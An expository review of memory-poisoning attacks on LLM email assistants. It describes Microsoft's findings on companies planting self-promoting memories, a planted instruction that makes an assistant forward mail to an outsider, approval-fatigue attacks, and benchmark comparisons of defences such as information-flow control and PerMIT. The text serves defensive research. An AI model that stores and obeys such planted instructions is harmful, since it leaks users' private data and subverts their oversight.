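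The best evidence that people try to poison memory for their own ends is Microsoft's February 2026 report on 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants. Microsoft's researchers found the companies' prompts by examining links in email traffic. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and some of the tools for making the links were freely available as marketing aids. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot assistant.

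Each of these prompts told the assistant to remember a flattering claim about the company, usually that it was a trusted source, and the assistant would store that claim. The links also put the company's words into the box where the user normally types, so a system that recorded the source of each memory could have listed the user as the author.

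## Mitigations and what later tests show about them

Bryan and colleagues propose two mitigations at the end of their case study. Authenticated memorization would require outside authentication or validation for every memory update, so the assistant could no longer decide alone what to save. Contextual validation would check that recalled memories are relevant and accurate before they influence the assistant's actions. Bryan and colleagues report no test of either proposal and don't specify who or what would do the checking.

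### Microsoft's proposals and the forwarding instruction

If the assistant needed the user's approval for every memory update, the user would probably refuse a request to remember to send mail about code to an outside address. This only works if the user reads the request, and Microsoft's Red Team later found that it bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. The taxonomy describes an attacker who floods a user with approval requests until the user stops reading them.

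An assistant that words its own approval request might make a memory update sound harmless, for example by asking to save "a new procedure for API emails". Microsoft now advises developers to generate approval prompts from the underlying tool call instead of the agent's description. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

Authentication could instead mean verifying who sent the email. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account would pass this check, and even a real colleague normally has no right to redirect someone else's mail to an outsider.

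Contextual validation has a more basic problem because it doesn't test whether the source of a memory had the authority to give the order. A relevance check could easily pass the planted instruction, since the search returned it for being relevant to emails about code. An accuracy check is hard to apply to a command, which is neither true nor false. A checker could try to determine whether the user really wants the forwarding, but it couldn't tell from the stored sentence, especially if the assistant saved it as the user's own wish.

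The taxonomy's general controls would affect the attack at other points. One is to give each component only the memory access it needs. Microsoft's assistant could read incoming mail and write to all three kinds of memory, and without that write access it could not have saved the instruction. Another is to set trust boundaries between types of memory, so that the system doesn't automatically trust what it has stored. Bryan and colleagues also recommend techniques for separating data from instructions, although these can only make an injection less likely to work.

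In its post announcing the taxonomy, Microsoft also says developers should control the structure and format of stored items. A memory with fields only for a contact's name and preferred meeting time has no field for a forwarding rule. A free-text field would allow one, but much of what an assistant should remember doesn't fit into fixed fields.

Monitoring memory and letting users edit it might not prevent the first leak but could stop later ones. Repairing the memory would also require finding any other entries the instruction had spread to.

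As a last safeguard, the software could place a fixed limit on tool use, such as refusing to send mail outside the company unless the user had named the recipient. This would have stopped the forwarding even after the assistant had stored, recalled and obeyed the instruction. However, it would hinder an assistant that answers customers, and would not stop mail to a compromised account inside the company. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that developers must weigh such limits against the value of an agent's autonomy.

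### Checking a memory's authority

Xu and colleagues built a memory firewall that checks authority directly. When information arrives, the software records its source in a field that the model cannot change. A claim in memory then has no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

authority(claim) ≤ min {authority(source) : source supports claim}

Before each tool call, the firewall compares that authority with the risk of the action. A memory from an outside source can support a search for information, but sending an email requires something the user has confirmed. The planted instruction came from an email, so it could not authorise the forwarding, no matter how the assistant had reworded it.

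Xu and colleagues tested attacks meant to cause unauthorised high-risk actions such as purchases. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, attacks with indirect wording succeeded 93% of the time, both without a defence and with a filter for malicious text. The firewall blocked all of these attacks and still allowed actions the user had confirmed.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested a similar rule on eight larger models. Under this rule, a memory from an untrusted source cannot lead to a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that action. One test reproduced Trojan Hippo, an attack in which a poisoned memory makes an agent send the user's private data to an outsider. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 44% when a model judged whether each memory looked malicious, and 0% with Louck's rule.

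In a separate test on three models, a judge strict enough to let through fewer than 5% of attacks allowed only a third of legitimate actions. The rule based on origin stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action.

Both systems depend on correct source labels. If the software labels incoming emails as the user's messages, as the course code does, a firewall would treat the planted instruction as the user's own. Louck's rule restricts only consequential actions, so an agent could still repeat a false memory in an answer.

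### Trojan Hippo Bench

The closest later test to Microsoft's experiment is *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who devised Trojan Hippo. They built an email assistant that can read, search, send and forward mail. The assistant reads one malicious email, and up to 100 harmless sessions follow before the user mentions private details about money, health, a legal case, tax or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker.

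An automated search tuned the malicious email to each topic, memory design and defence, which makes the benchmark a harder test of a defence than one fixed email would be. Each success rate comes from 60 runs on cases not used in the search.

Das and colleagues compared four memory designs:

- **RAG** cuts past conversations into short passages and retrieves the eight most relevant.
- **Mem0** uses a model to extract short facts, then retrieves the ten most relevant.
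- **An explicit list** contains notes that the assistant chooses to save, all of which go into the system prompt.
- **Recent history** keeps as much of the past conversation as fits in the model's input.

Microsoft's assistant combined features of two of these, because it chose what to save and then searched its memories with RAG.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate. The second is usefulness, measured as the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task when there is no attack.

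| Defence | RAG | Mem0 | Explicit list | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 99% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 74% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only user messages | 5% / 89% | 10% / 76% | not applicable | 5% / 75% |
| Refuse writes after untrusted input | 5% / 71% | 5% / 66% | 0% / 54% | 0% / 57% |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 30% / 89% | 20% / 79% | 85% / 59% | not applicable |
| Information-flow control | 0% / 71% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 51% | 0% / 57% |

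Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the difference between 0% and 5% is too small to rank the defences. GPT-5-mini was less vulnerable in some designs, with attack success rates of 15% to 85% without defences. Every defence reduced these rates to 0%, except that shortening entries left a 15% success rate with RAG.

An average can hide a task that no longer works at all, so Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean. For success rates *u*₁ to *u*₇, this is

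7 / (1/*u*₁ + 1/*u*₂ + … + 1/*u*₇)

and it falls to zero if any one of the rates does. In the RAG design, it was 99% without a defence, 70% when the assistant stored only user messages, and 88% with shortened entries. It was zero with the other two defences.

Storing only user messages keeps both the malicious email and everything the assistant has written out of memory. With RAG, the assistant's success rate at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%, while most other tasks were unaffected. For an assistant that mainly handles email, this mitigation looks like the best compromise of the four. But it would have failed in Microsoft's experiment if the software had labelled incoming emails as user messages.

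Of these defences, refusing writes is the closest to authenticated memorization, but it blocks writes automatically instead of requiring approval. Once the assistant has read the inbox, it can't save anything more to memory in that session. Two kinds of task failed completely because they relied on remembering something from such a session. Microsoft's assistant always started from an incoming email, so this rule would have prevented it from learning anything from its work.

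Limiting the length of entries is a crude form of Microsoft's advice to control the format of stored items. The aim is to separate the attacker's instruction from the condition that triggers it, but an instruction that fits within the limit is stored intact. The limit made no difference to the attack on the explicit list. A format that restricted the content of entries as well as their length might work better, but Das and colleagues did not test one.

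### Why the safest policy blocks replies

Information-flow control lets the assistant store and recall the planted instruction, then blocks the email that would leak the data. Das and colleagues' version labels each session as tainted or untainted and follows four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or recalls a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
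3. Each new memory takes the current label of the session in which the assistant saves it.
4. In a tainted session, the software refuses every request to send, reply to or forward mail.

This provably stops the attack, however persuasive the planted instruction is to the model. The assistant saved the instruction after reading the inbox, so the memory is tainted, and recalling it in a later session taints that session too. The fourth rule allows the assistant to send email only in an untainted session, so the recalled instruction cannot cause it to send one.

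The same rules block ordinary replies. If the user asks the assistant to read a colleague's email and answer it, reading the email taints the session, so the software will not send the answer. The rules apply regardless of what the reply contains or who will receive it. Under them, Microsoft's assistant could only ignore an email or notify the user, who would have to send any reply by hand.

The guarantee holds only if the taint label follows outside content everywhere. It does not cover cases where an agent writes tainted text into an untainted memory, or where information is hidden in the details of a tool call.

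The published averages suggest that the code did not fully implement the rules. Three of the seven kinds of task involve reading the inbox and then sending a reply, so the policy should block all three. Blocking them would limit the average to 57%, but the average with RAG was 71%. Das and colleagues list only two kinds of task as falling to zero.

A coding error could explain this. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's code and found that searching the inbox marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but not in the part that the send tool read. With the model GLM-5, attacks got past the policy in 2 of 20 cases with Mem0 and 2 of 20 with the explicit list. The logs don't show whether a poisoned memory triggered the emails sent in those cases. The proof still holds for the policy as written, but a developer who relies on it also has to check every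 tool.

### Adding a confirmation step

PerMIT is a memory system that lets the assistant use outside content once it has been approved. The main model, which plans and calls tools, receives only a placeholder for untrusted text. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory. Before the main model can use the text behind a placeholder, the software displays the exact text, its source and the user's original request. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the text.

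With this system, Microsoft's assistant could not have read the poisoned email until someone released its text. That permission would not have covered sending, so the software would have required a second approval before the outsider's address reached the send tool. The second approval is much closer to a test of authority than a relevance check is, because it depends on whether the assistant may send mail to that address.

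Jiang and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that any value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user either typed or approved for that tool. The proof assumes that approvals reflect what the user intends, so it doesn't cover careless approvals.

PerMIT was also tested on Trojan Hippo Bench with four other models. In the PerMIT runs, an attack counted as successful if the attacker's address reached the send tool. The test let the assistant act and also tried to pass the address to the tool directly. The table again gives the attack success rate, then average usefulness. The first four rows use RAG.

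| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 86% | 10% / 73% | 80% / 68% | 20% / 99% |
| Information-flow control | 0% / 47% | 0% / 53% | 0% / 48% | 0% / 67% |
| A-MemGuard | 0% / 61% | 15% / 73% | 70% / 66% | 25% / 84% |
| LLM-Auditor | 0% / 72% | 5% / 72% | 0% / 68% | 0% / 92% |
| PerMIT, accepting everything | 0% / 97% | 10% / 93% | 10% / 91% | 0% / 89% |
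| PerMIT, model confirms | 0% / 93% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 91% | 0% / 83% |

The attack never worked on Claude, even without a defence, so the Claude results provide little evidence about security. With Kimi, however, PerMIT reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 10% even when the gate accepted every request, so most of the improvement did not come from rejecting attacks at the gate. The separate reading model sometimes returned clean text or refused to cooperate, so the confirming model had nothing malicious to judge. The zeros in the last row therefore don't measure how well a model recognises an attack when asked to confirm it.

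A-MemGuard and LLM-Auditor come closest to testing contextual validation, because both check memories after recall. A-MemGuard looks for memories that lead to different reasoning from the others, and it made little difference here. LLM-Auditor has a model examine each recalled memory separately and stopped nearly all the attacks. That is a better result than the argument about relevance would lead one to expect, perhaps because a model can flag an order to email private data as suspicious even when the order is relevant. But Jiang and colleagues reused attacks prepared for an undefended assistant, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to the auditor. Louck's content judge let through 44% when tested on a reproduction of the same attack.

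When the main model confirmed content itself, it wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of confirmation requests during harmless tasks. Two smaller models rejected between 8% and 32%, and one of them reduced Kimi's usefulness to 71%. The software made roughly one request per harmless task. A person who had to answer them all could develop the same fatigue that weakens other approval prompts, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure human effort. They also did not search for attacks tuned to fool the confirming models.

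PerMIT remembers approvals to limit repeated questions. Once a user has approved an outside address for the send tool, the assistant can send to that address again without asking, even for a different task and with different message text. Louck's system instead ties each approval to one action and cancels it after use, which prevents such reuse but means asking the user more often.
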